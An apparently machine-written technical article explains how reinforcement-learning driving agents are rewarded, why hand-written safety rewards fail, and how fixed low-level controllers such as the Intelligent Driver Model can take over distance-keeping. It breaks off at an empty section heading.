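# Fixed Low-Level Driving Policies in Place of Hand-Written Safety Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

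## Reinforcement learning and the layers of an automated driver

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries out actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings higher totals. In automated driving, engineers write the reward function, the rule that produces those numbers. If the agent controls the pedals and steering wheel directly, it has to learn everything from that function, including how to keep its distance, stay in its lane and avoid crashes. An alternative design leaves those tasks to fixed low-level policies, which are ready-made controllers or already trained networks that turn the traffic situation into acceleration and steering and do not change while the agent learns. The agent then only chooses among these policies or sets their targets, such as a lane or a desired speed, and its reward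 can be reduced to something like progress minus a penalty for crashing.

### A truck on a three-lane highway

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2018), in *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a driving task simple enough to illustrate all the terms. A 16.5-metre truck and trailer starts in the middle lane of a simulated highway, with eight cars around it, slower ones ahead and faster ones behind. The truck is the ego vehicle, the usual term for the vehicle being controlled. Its top speed is 25 m/s (90 km/h).

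The agent receives the *state* once a second and then picks an *action*. The state is a list of 27 numbers that give the truck's speed, whether a lane exists to the left and to the right, and the relative position, relative speed and lane of each car. Hoel and colleagues trained two agents with different sets of actions. The lane-only agent can stay in its lane, move left or move right, while a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets the truck's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. The speed-and-lane agent works without the IDM and can hold its speed, accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 2 or 9 m/s², or change lanes at constant speed. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training changes this rule.

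The *reward* each second is the distance covered divided by the greatest distance the truck could have covered, so it is 1 at full speed and 0.8 at 20 m/s. The truck receives −10 for colliding or driving off the road, and either one ends the episode (a single run of the simulation). It also receives −10 for coming within 4.8 metres, one car length, of another vehicle, but the episode continues. Each lane change subtracts 1.

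The agent does not maximise the next reward but the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Hoel and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 seconds away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Suppose the truck is behind a car doing 20 m/s. Staying there indefinitely gives a reward of 0.8 per second, for a return of 0.8 / (1 − 0.99) = 80. Pulling out incurs a penalty of 1 and then gives a reward of 1 per second, for a return of about 99. A policy that maximises the return will therefore overtake, although the reward has no term for overtaking. Driving at full speed into the car ahead, with the crash in the third second, gives a return of 1 + 0.99 − 9.8, or roughly −7.8.

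### Two ways of learning

Q-learning estimates a number Q(s, a) for each state and action. This number is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Given good estimates, the agent just takes the action with the highest Q-value. Correct estimates must also be consistent from one step to the next, so that Q(s, a) equals, on average, the reward r plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

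A Deep Q-Network (DQN) is a neural network that produces these estimates. Training adjusts its weights to shrink the squared gap between the two sides of that equation. Successive moments on a highway are too similar to make good training material, so the algorithm stores past steps in a memory (half a million for the truck) and trains on small random batches drawn from it. It also computes the right-hand side with an older copy of the network, because otherwise every update would change the target. To find out what untried actions do, the agent acts at random all the time at the start of training, and one time in ten by the end of the truck's training.

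Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. One network, the actor, gives each action a probability, and another, the critic, estimates the return from the current state. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, its advantage A is positive and training makes it more likely. A single unlucky batch of experience can push such a policy a long way in a bad direction, and PPO's remedy is a limit on the size of each change. Let ρ be the action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO maximises the average of

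min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two bounds. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, give 0.1 or 0.2 as typical values of ε. With 0.2, a good action that had a probability of 10% earns no further credit once it passes 12% in that round of updates. DQN needs a finite menu of actions, whereas PPO copes with a menu or with continuous quantities such as a steering angle. A choice among a few low-level policies is a menu, so it suits both.

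### Where the training happens

Agents crash often before they learn to avoid collisions, so nearly all of this work is done in simulators, which differ in what they model.

SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) is a traffic simulator in which each surrounding vehicle follows one rule for keeping behind the vehicle ahead and another for changing lanes. Its vehicle physics is simple, so Rezaee, Yadmellat and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-lane Cruising Using Hierarchical Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, had their agent send SUMO a desired speed and a position across the road instead of pedal and steering commands. They later moved the trained agent, without retraining, to Webots, a robot simulator with much more realistic vehicle dynamics. SUMO's own driving rules are an imperfect safety benchmark, because the ego vehicle still had about 1.6 collisions per 1,000 steps when those rules drove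 it in the same tests, though the other simulated vehicles may have caused some of them.

CARLA models individual cars and their sensors. According to Delavari and colleagues, it computes wheel friction, suspension and centre of mass, and renders streets, weather and daylight for simulated cameras, radar and LiDAR (laser scanners). An agent in CARLA can learn from images, which SUMO does not provide.

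A third kind of test replays recordings of real traffic. The other vehicles move exactly as recorded, which makes their behaviour realistic until the ego vehicle does something the recorded driver did not. A car behind may then drive into the ego vehicle, because that car's path is already fixed. The nuPlan benchmark, built on recorded city driving, also has a mode in which the IDM moves the other cars so that they react to the ego vehicle. However, in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a study of how well driving policies generalise, nuPlan ran too slowly for the planner to simulate several candidate actions before choosing, so the planner took the policy's most likely action.

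### The layers

Automated cars rarely run on a single policy. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes four layers. The top layer, route planning, picks the roads, and the survey found no reinforcement learning there. Below it, a behaviour planner decides on manoeuvres, a motion planner turns each manoeuvre into a trajectory, and a controller keeps the car on that trajectory.

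In the architecture that *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) describes, the behaviour layer gives the motion planner a path, a point on it about 5 seconds ahead and a target speed for that point. The motion planner finds a way to get there that the car can physically follow and passengers will tolerate, and a separate obstacle avoider may still slow the car down. The documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, specifies the handover between layers in more detail in *Planning component design* and gives update rates in *Defining temporal performance metrics on components*. Those rates were observed in a demonstration run and are not Autoware requirements.

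| Layer | Receives | Produces | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour planner | Route, map, nearby road users, traffic lights | Rough path with a point about every metre, and the area in which the car may drive | Once a second for the truck of Hoel and colleagues |
| Motion planner | Path and drivable area | Trajectory, typically 10 seconds long in steps of 0.1 seconds | About 10 times a second in Autoware |
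| Controller | Trajectory | Steering, throttle and brake commands | About 33 times a second in Autoware |

Researchers have applied reinforcement learning at several of these levels. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that behaviour planners use it mostly for turning decisions and lane changes, while other designs use it to compute steering and acceleration directly. The truck's lane-only agent is a behaviour planner in this sense. The IDM controls speed at a lower level, and a separate steering model carries out the lane change, which takes 2 to 3 seconds.

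### Decisions that last

A lane change lasts longer than one time step, but the textbook form of reinforcement learning, with one action per step, can't represent an action that does. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the *option* to represent such actions. An option has three parts: an initiation set, which contains the states where it may start; a policy, which picks the actions while it runs; and a termination condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there. In one of the paper's examples, a robot docks with its charger. The option may start wherever the charger is in sight, and it ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. A change to the left lane can also be written as an option. It may start wherever there is a left lane, its policy steers the truck, and it ends when the truck is in the middle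 of the new lane.

Options can also end after a fixed time. In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2024), the agent chooses a desired speed or a time gap, meaning the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the truck's own speed. The IDM then recomputes the acceleration every 0.1 seconds, and after 1 second the agent chooses again. A lane change takes 4 seconds, because the truck crosses a 3.2-metre lane at 0.8 m/s, and the agent cannot choose again until it is over.

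Q-learning needs only a small change to work with options. If an option runs for k steps, the agent adds up the discounted rewards from those steps and multiplies the value of the state where the option ends by γᵏ instead of γ.

Fixed low-level policies have a greater effect on what the agent can achieve. Sutton and colleagues tested planning on a grid of four rooms, with options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways. When the goal was a doorway, two rounds of calculation gave every cell an accurate value. With single-cell moves, two rounds reached only the cells nearest the goal. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not solve the task, since they lead only to doorways. The same limit applies on the road. If the shortest time gap the agent can select is 1 second, as it is for the truck of Pathare and colleagues, the agent cannot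 follow more closely, even if it would gain by doing so.

Committing to a manoeuvre is also risky, because traffic can change partway through. Rezaee and colleagues consider it dangerous to give a behaviour command any fixed duration, and their behaviour planner can revise its decision at every step. Sutton and colleagues had already shown that an agent can do better than planned if it drops an option as soon as switching has a higher estimated value.

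### The central proposal

An agent that controls acceleration gets more reward for driving faster until it hits the car in front, so its reward function also needs a term that encourages it to keep its distance. That term may be unnecessary if the agent only chooses lanes and a lower-level controller keeps the distance, because the controller brakes for the vehicle ahead whichever lane the agent chooses.

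The early training of the two truck agents is consistent with this. In the versions with the better network design, the speed-and-lane agent began by accelerating most of the time and ran into the cars ahead. The lane-only agent began by staying in its lane, and at its first evaluation after training started it finished every test run without a collision, though it was often stuck behind slower traffic. But Hoel and colleagues gave both agents the same reward, including the near-collision penalty, so their experiment doesn't show whether the lane-only agent needed that penalty. The lane-change penalty did matter, because without it an agent kept alternating between requests to move left and right and drove the truck between two lanes.

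Other designs extend this idea. In *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021), the agent chooses among several controllers that are not learned, each with its own safety constraints. The paper argues that these constraints make the whole system safe, which is true only if they hold in every situation the agent's choices lead to. In *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025), the agent chooses driving intents, such as "left lane change" or "brake", for a low-level pilot to carry out. The study excluded scenarios that required a lane change in under 6.5 seconds because the pilot needs time to complete one, so its results do not cover the most urgent manoeuvres.

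The low-level policy can also be a trained network. Rezaee and colleagues trained their motion planner first and then trained the behaviour planner on top of it. The behaviour planner's reward has only two terms, one for speed and one against lane changes to the left. Safe following distance still had to be written by hand as a reward, but in the motion planner.

Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani removed distance from the reward in their later work on trucks. In their 2024 experiments, the basic reward penalized a near collision as heavily as a real one, even though the IDM was already keeping the gap. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) kept the same eight actions and cut the reward to income for arriving, the cost of a crash, the driver's wages and the electricity bill. The rules about distance are now in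 the IDM and in a filter that removes lane changes into gaps that are too small. The filter calculates the smallest acceptable gap with the IDM's formula.

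## Why safe driving is hard to write into a reward

An agent with direct control of the car can learn safety only from its reward, which in most published work is a sum of several terms. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* sorts these terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. A typical sum has a bonus for speed or distance covered, penalties for straying from the lane centre, following too closely and steering or braking harshly, and a large one-off penalty for a crash. Recent papers still use such sums. *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) weights three terms for trajectory quality, risk avoidance and progress to the goal. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) builds its highway driver from options but still trains it on a weighted sum of penalties.

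### How a sum trades safety for speed

*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a compact reward of this kind. At each step the agent receives

R = β₁ × (metres gained along the lane) + β₂ × v/80 − β₃ × |y|/w + E,

where v is the speed in km/h, y the distance from the lane centre and w the lane width. E is zero until the episode ends, when it becomes a bonus for finishing the route or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road.

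Suppose β₂ and β₃ are both 1. A car that straddles the line between two lanes at 80 km/h gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from the speed and lane terms. A car in the middle of its lane at 40 km/h also gets 0.5, so the distance term gives the faster car a higher total reward. Doubling β₃ would correct this case but also double the penalty for moving aside for a cyclist.

Other reward terms cause similar problems. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises the squared difference between a car's speed and 15 m/s. A car that follows slower traffic at 10 m/s therefore loses 25 points per step before weighting, even if following is the only safe choice. Some designers also penalise hard braking to improve comfort, but this may conflict with safety, according to the review of reward functions.

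The crash penalty is meant to outweigh the reward for risky driving, but it is often small. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs a 2019 reward for driving through a roundabout in the CARLA simulator. The agent earns up to 5 points per 0.1 seconds for its speed and loses 10 for a collision, so 0.2 seconds at the highest-scoring speed offsets the penalty for a crash.

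A crash also ends the episode, and losing the rest of the trip's reward is a much stronger deterrent than the 10-point penalty. But this deters the agent only if there is reward left to lose. If an obstacle permanently blocks the lane, the agent loses 0.1 points per step by waiting, which adds up to 50 over the 50-second time limit, or about 29 after discounting. It loses at most 11 by driving into the obstacle, including a point for leaving the lane.

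### Nineteen published rewards

To find out how common such faults are, Knox and colleagues collected every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for automated driving at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They found 13 and added six from respected venues that focus more on automated driving. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for close study, wrote to the authors for missing details, and then applied eight "sanity checks". A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

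| Check | What it looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers reward ways of driving, and none of the 8 studied closely discusses a guarantee |
| Preference order | A higher return for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
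| Risk tolerance | Acceptance of more crashes than people would accept | All 9 accept more than a drunk teenager's crash rate |
| Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that earns reward | No catastrophic case, but a racing agent kept to the middle of the track at the expense of its racing line |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but has no term | No count; passenger experience is the example |
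| Redundant attributes | Two terms for the same outcome | No count; crash and repair costs are the example |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until the trained agent drives acceptably | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | No full account of reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

The check on preference order compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car. The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 for moving fully into the wrong lane or onto the pavement, and 0.00002 for wrecking the car completely. On a 1-kilometre route, a crash at 60 km/h halfway along returns

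500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501,

while the parked car gets 0. Wrecking the car costs as much as 0.02 millimetres of progress earns.

A completed trip returns 1,003, so an agent trained on the reward won't necessarily aim for a crash. The fault matters when the agent cannot complete the trip reliably, because parking would not be the better choice even if a crash were certain.

Having a motion planner carry out an agent's decisions does not by itself fix a faulty reward. One of the seven faulty rewards was for an agent that chose manoeuvres for a planner to execute. Under that reward, a parked car scored −3,711, mostly because of a penalty for driving below the desired speed, while a crashed car scored +175.

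Two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, and for these Knox and colleagues worked out how much risk they accept. The more cautious one comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It takes 0.1 points per 0.1 seconds, another 0.1 whenever the car changes speed, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. On a typical 40-metre trip, success returns about −31, parking until time runs out −120, and a crash halfway about −2,342. (The paper's appendix prints −516 for the crash, but only −2,342 fits the formula and the final result.) Driving and parking have the same expected return when the share q of successful trips satisfies

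−120 = −31q − 2,342(1 − q),

which gives q ≈ 0.962. That is one crash in 26 trips, or one per 1.02 kilometres. Any car that does better than this gets a higher return for driving than for staying parked.

Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. The human figure is rough, because it multiplies the age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to account for alcohol. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, these drivers would still crash about 200 times less often.

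Such lenient penalties have a practical purpose. The agent drives badly early in training, and if the crash penalty is large enough, it may learn to stand still. Huang, Sheng and colleagues saw this in 2026 when they trained an agent in CARLA with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. On the test routes, the agent averaged 0.45 km/h and never reached a destination. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the crash penalty gradually to its true value.

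### Why a penalty for short gaps changes the task

If an agent receives reward only for arriving and for not crashing, it gets very little feedback along the way. Designers therefore add shaping, which is extra reward that guides the agent towards good behaviour. Penalties for leaving the lane centre or following other vehicles too closely usually serve this purpose.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which extra rewards are safe to add, in the sense that the best policies stay the same. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an additional

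F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the extra rewards may speed up learning but cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of extra reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about how the task works.

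A penalty for short gaps usually has a different form from potential-based shaping. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every second it spends less than a second behind the vehicle ahead, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 per second. It then loses about 9.5 points for ten seconds of tailgating. To turn this penalty into potential-based shaping, the designer would set the potential Φ to −1 when the gap is short and 0 otherwise. The agent would lose 0.99 on closing up, gain 0.01 for each second it stayed there and gain 1 on dropping back. After discounting, these sum to zero. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, similarly says that direct shaping rewards the robot for the state it is in, while potential-based shaping rewards it for improvement.

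A gap penalty that permanently discourages tailgating has to change the task, and the change is not always an improvement. A car merging into dense traffic may need to accept a short gap for a few seconds, and the penalty can push it toward waiting at the end of the ramp instead. The truck agents of Hoel, Wolff and Laine lost a point for every lane change, and Knox and colleagues object to a similar penalty in another paper because it discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian acting unpredictably.

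A designer could reasonably penalize following closely in the reward for its own sake, since it frightens passengers and may break traffic law. The penalty's weight should then reflect the fright and the offence, and it will probably differ from the weight that best prevents crashes.

### Accidents too rare to learn from

Dropping the gap penalty and relying on the crash penalty creates another problem, which *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) sets out mathematically. In a manoeuvre such as overtaking, an accident has probability p and gives a return of −r, and every other outcome gives a return between −1 and 1. Accidents lower the expected return by p × r. If that product is small, a reckless policy can earn a higher expected return than a careful one by completing more manoeuvres.

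Suppose an accident has probability p of one in a million and carries a penalty r, while a completed overtake earns 1 and an abandoned one earns −1. Before accident penalties, a cautious policy that completes 80% of its overtakes averages 0.6, and a reckless policy that completes 95% averages 0.9. If the reckless policy causes one extra accident per million attempts, r must exceed 0.3 / 0.000001 = 300,000 for the cautious policy to have the higher average reward. For safety to outweigh the other gains, whatever they are, r must be far greater than 1/p, which is one million here.

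Penalties of that size make the returns extremely noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the variance of the return is at least

(p − p²)r² − 2p(1 − p)r − (1 − p)²,

which is close to pr² when r is large. For r = 10 million, the variance is about 0.000001 × 10¹⁴ = 100 million, and the standard deviation is 10,000. The difference between the cautious and the reckless overtaker was 0.3 before accidents. Measuring an average return with a standard error of 0.1 would take (10,000 / 0.1)² = 10 billion attempts. With r at only a million it would still take 100 million.

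The agent also needs a million attempts on average to experience one accident, and until then it receives no penalty for driving recklessly. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO commonly subtract a baseline from the return to reduce noise, but this helps little here because the algorithm would have to estimate the baseline from the same noisy returns.

These numbers assume that accidents happen in training as rarely as they do on the road. A simulator can make accidents far more frequent by starting the car in dangerous situations, but someone has to choose those situations, and the agent won't see any kind of accident that nobody thought of. Near misses are also more frequent than accidents, but rewarding the agent for avoiding them brings back the gap penalty.

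### Desires above hard constraints

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that the rules against accidents should be kept outside the learned part of the system. In their design, a learned policy takes the traffic state as input and outputs a set of "desires". A non-learned trajectory planner then finds the path that best fits these desires while satisfying fixed safety constraints. The learned policy handles comfort and strategy, so its reward no longer needs an accident penalty in the millions.

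The desires consist of a target speed, a lateral position and a label for each nearby vehicle. The position can be the centre of a lane or the line between two lanes. Each label specifies whether the planner should give way to the vehicle, go ahead of it or stay clear of its path.

The planner considers trajectories of ten points, 0.1 seconds apart. Each trajectory's total penalty is the sum of the squared differences from the target speed, the distances from the target position and a penalty for each labelled vehicle. If a vehicle is labelled "give way", the car should reach the point where their paths cross at least half a second after that vehicle does. If the car would get there at time t and the other vehicle at time u, the penalty for that vehicle is u − t + 0.5, or zero if that is negative. For example, if the car would arrive at 0.6 seconds and the other vehicle at 0.8, the penalty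 is 0.7.

The planner rejects any trajectory that leaves the roadway or comes close to where another vehicle will be at about the same time, however low the trajectory's cost. A preference for going first therefore cannot outweigh avoiding a collision, as it could in a weighted sum. The planner's cost is still a weighted sum with hand-chosen weights, but it is only used to choose among trajectories that satisfy these hard constraints.

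How much safety this provides depends on the planner's predictions of the other vehicles and on the length of the trajectory. At 16 m/s, the speed in the paper's example, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² is still moving at 7 m/s after one second. Constraints on one second of driving therefore cannot guarantee that the car can stop in time, unless they also require a safe way to continue from the trajectory's last point.

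Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried the design on a double merge, where two streams of traffic join and some vehicles in each must cross to the other side before the road splits again. An agent that starts 300 metres before a 100-metre merging area and makes ten decisions a second will make about 250 in one episode. The noise in policy-gradient learning grows with the number of decisions, so they used an *option graph* to break the driving decision into smaller ones.

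The agent starts at the top of the graph and makes one choice at each node. It first determines whether it is already in the merging area, then decides whether to change lanes. For a change from lane 2 to lane 3, "go" sets the target position to 3, "push" sets it to 2.5, so the car drives on the line and presses for space, and "stay" leaves it at 2. The agent then chooses whether to speed up, slow down or hold speed, and assigns a label to each vehicle. A high-level choice such as changing lanes can last a second or more, and the agent can learn the labels from episodes of 2 to 3 seconds. Both reduce the number of steps that matter to a learning update by about a factor of ten.

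The policies at the nodes were first trained to imitate human drivers. Training then continued in a simulator, where one group of cars learned while another drove with fixed policies, and the two groups swapped roles over ten rounds. The results are videos, with no collision counts and no comparison with an agent trained on a large crash penalty. The simulator, the planner and some of the data are proprietary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the work a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. When they proposed the design, the case for it therefore rested on the mathematics. *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* later applied a similar division, with a learned agent above several constrained controllers.

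### Repairs to the reward itself

Other researchers have tried to improve the reward while leaving the driving to the agent. CaRL, a driving agent from 2025, is rewarded for little more than progress along the route. Most attempts keep the separate objectives but change how the reward combines them.

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, so that no weights are needed. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts a fatal crash on the same scale as fuel and time. The truck reward of Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani takes the same approach, counting wages and electricity costs. Rare accidents are still a problem, however. If a trip has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, the expected cost is $11.60 but the standard deviation is about $11,600, so an agent would have to estimate the expected cost from samples with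 a spread about a thousand times larger.

Another approach ranks the objectives. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that predicts a separate range of returns for each objective. The agent compares its possible actions on the most important objective, discards those that are clearly worse and compares the rest on the next objective. A large gain in comfort therefore can't compensate for a clear loss of safety. In CARLA, this agent completed more trips successfully and had fewer collisions than one with the same kind of network trained on a single combined reward.

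Under a strict ranking, the slightest gain in clearance from other vehicles would outweigh any amount of progress, and the car might never move. Abouelazm and colleagues avoid this by giving each objective a tolerance and treating two actions as equally good if they differ by less than that. Somebody still has to set the tolerances, which determine how much safety the agent may give up for progress, as the weights did.

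Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, multiply the terms. The agent steers and accelerates directly, and at each step without a crash it receives

R = speed factor × centring factor × heading factor × stability factor,

where each factor lies between 0 and 1. If a car scores 1 on three factors and 0.1 on centring, an equally weighted average gives it 0.78 and the product gives it 0.1. A crash brings a separate large penalty.

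The speed factor is highest at a target speed that depends on how dangerous the scene looks. Huang and colleagues estimate the danger with a network that measures how well a picture matches a sentence. It compares a top-down view of the traffic with "The road is clear with no car accidents" and with a sentence about two cars that have collided. If the front camera shows a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal, a larger vision-language model writes a description of the risk, which is also used in the comparison. In the most dangerous scenes the target speed is zero, so a car that stops for a pedestrian can receive full reward, while one that stops on a clear road receives little or nothing. The vision-language models are used only in training, so they do not slow the car's reactions afterwards.

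Huang and colleagues tested the agent on ten routes in its training town and compared it with agents trained on other rewards. Three of them show the contrast most clearly.

| Reward | Trips completed | Average speed | Average speed at collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of factors (DriveVLM-RL) | 57% | 14.5 km/h | 1.75 km/h |
| Hand-tuned weighted sum | 50% | 24.3 km/h | 16.0 km/h |
| Collision penalty only | 0% | 0.45 km/h | 0.29 km/h |

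The difference in completed trips between the product and the weighted sum is well within the variation between training runs. The product agent's lower impact speed is more convincing, and it also had 0.2 collisions per trip, against 0.5 for the weighted-sum agent. How much of this comes from multiplying is unclear, because when Huang and colleagues removed the product, they also removed the speed, centring, heading and stability factors and trained on the picture scores alone. That agent completed 40% of its trips and hit things at 9.5 km/h on average, in a single training run. Nobody trained an agent on the sum of the same four factors, which would settle the question.

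Multiplying the scores mainly stops good ones from making up for a very bad one. In the middle of the range, the car can still trade centring for speed, since full speed with a centring factor of 0.5 earns exactly as much as half speed with perfect centring. Multiplication can also punish the right decision, because a car that swerves far out of its lane to avoid a child gets a centring factor near zero and therefore almost no reward.

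Huang and colleagues also removed the crash penalty to test whether the agent could learn safe driving from the picture scores without it. The agent hit pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists 476 times during training, compared with 556 and 608 times for two other agents, but 27% of its last hundred training episodes still included such a collision. The standard version completed 5.8% of its trips in four towns it had not trained in, while an agent with a hand-written reward for smooth driving completed 14.3%. The standard version's collisions there were slower, averaging 4.9 km/h compared with 10.8 km/h. All of these driving tests were in simulation.

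## How fixed policies keep distance, hold the lane and change lanes

In the simplest designs, the fixed policies that keep the distance and hold the lane are formulas from traffic research. One formula calculates acceleration from a few measurements, and another calculates steering. A third determines whether a lane change is acceptable, though the learned agent can make that decision instead. More elaborate systems search for a whole trajectory under constraints, but the formulas are easier to inspect because anyone can calculate their outputs by hand.

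### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used the IDM to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. Some rule-based planners in current benchmarks still use it to drive the ego vehicle. Its inputs are the car's own speed v, the bumper-to-bumper gap s to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed Δv. Its output is

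acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²],

where s* is the desired gap:

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

The designer sets the desired speed v₀, the desired time gap T, the minimum gap s₀ for standing traffic, the maximum acceleration a and the comfortable braking rate b. The truck agent of Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani adjusts v₀ and T while it drives. In *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making*, Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2019) call v₀ and T the set speed and the set time gap.

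On an empty road, the last term is zero, so the car starts from rest with acceleration a and accelerates less and less as it nears v₀. Behind another vehicle, the last term slows the car when the gap is short compared with s*, which grows with the car's speed and the closing speed.

Suppose a truck is driving at its desired speed of 25 m/s, 60 metres behind a car doing 20 m/s. With the settings that Hoel and colleagues took from the original paper for their highway simulation (T = 1.6 seconds, s₀ = 2 metres, a = 0.7 m/s² and b = 1.7 m/s²), the desired gap is

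s* = 2 + 25 × 1.6 + 25 × 5 / (2√(0.7 × 1.7)) ≈ 2 + 40 + 57 = 99 metres,

and the acceleration is 0.7 × [1 − 1 − (99/60)²] ≈ −1.9 m/s². That is noticeable braking, but far from an emergency stop. If the car ahead were also doing 25 m/s, the truck would brake at only 0.3 m/s².

The closing speed matters even more when the obstacle is stationary. A truck travelling at 25 m/s could stop for a queue 300 metres away by braking steadily at 1.0 m/s². The IDM starts more gently, at 0.8 m/s², and brakes harder later. If the queue is only 100 metres away, steady braking at 3.1 m/s² would be enough, but the IDM starts at 7.6 m/s² so that the truck can brake more gently afterwards. Treiber and colleagues show that in both cases the braking then tends towards the comfortable rate b.

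At 60 metres from the queue, the formula gives a deceleration of 21 m/s², more than twice what a car can manage on a dry road. The IDM is known for never crashing, but that depends on the car braking this hard when necessary, and without delay. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, point out that the model has no reaction time, which makes it safe even with a time gap of zero. Real sensors and brakes have a delay. With braking capped at 8 m/s², as in their simulations, a car doing 25 m/s also needs at least 39 metres to stop, whatever formula controls it.

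The IDM also doesn't keep the time gap it has as a setting. When two vehicles travel at the same steady speed v, the gap settles at

(s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴).

Behind a car doing 20 m/s, the truck stays 44 metres back, a time gap of 2.2 seconds instead of 1.6. Behind a car doing 24 m/s, it stays 104 metres back, or 4.3 seconds. The truck is then so close to its desired speed that its acceleration term is almost zero, and even a weak braking term at a long distance cancels it. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, consider this undesirable in cruise control, where "you should get what you want", and give a modified formula that settles at exactly s₀ + vT. The same argument applies to a learned agent that chooses the time gap, because with the original formula the effect of its choice depends on the speed of the car ahead.

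Settings also make a large difference. *Decision-making for Autonomous Vehicles on Highway* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) simulated highway traffic with a maximum acceleration of 6 m/s², comfortable braking of 5 m/s², a minimum gap of 10 metres and a time gap of 1.5 seconds. In the truck's situation, a vehicle with these settings would brake at 5.8 m/s², three times as hard. Two studies that both train their agents in "IDM traffic" can therefore surround them with vehicles that drive very differently.

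At very small gaps the formula can produce negative speeds. If a car with the truck's settings stands 1 metre behind another, its acceleration is 0.7 × [1 − (2/1)²] = −2.1 m/s², so it starts to reverse. Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, prove that from some starting positions the speed falls to minus infinity within a finite time. Such positions may come up often in simulations with lane changes and on-ramps, where a vehicle can suddenly appear just ahead. Simulators such as SUMO clip the impossible values, which hides the problem, but the simulated vehicles then no longer follow the IDM exactly, and results proved about the IDM may not hold for them. Albeaik and colleagues propose small changes to the formula that keep the speed from going negative.

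### A worst case to compare it with

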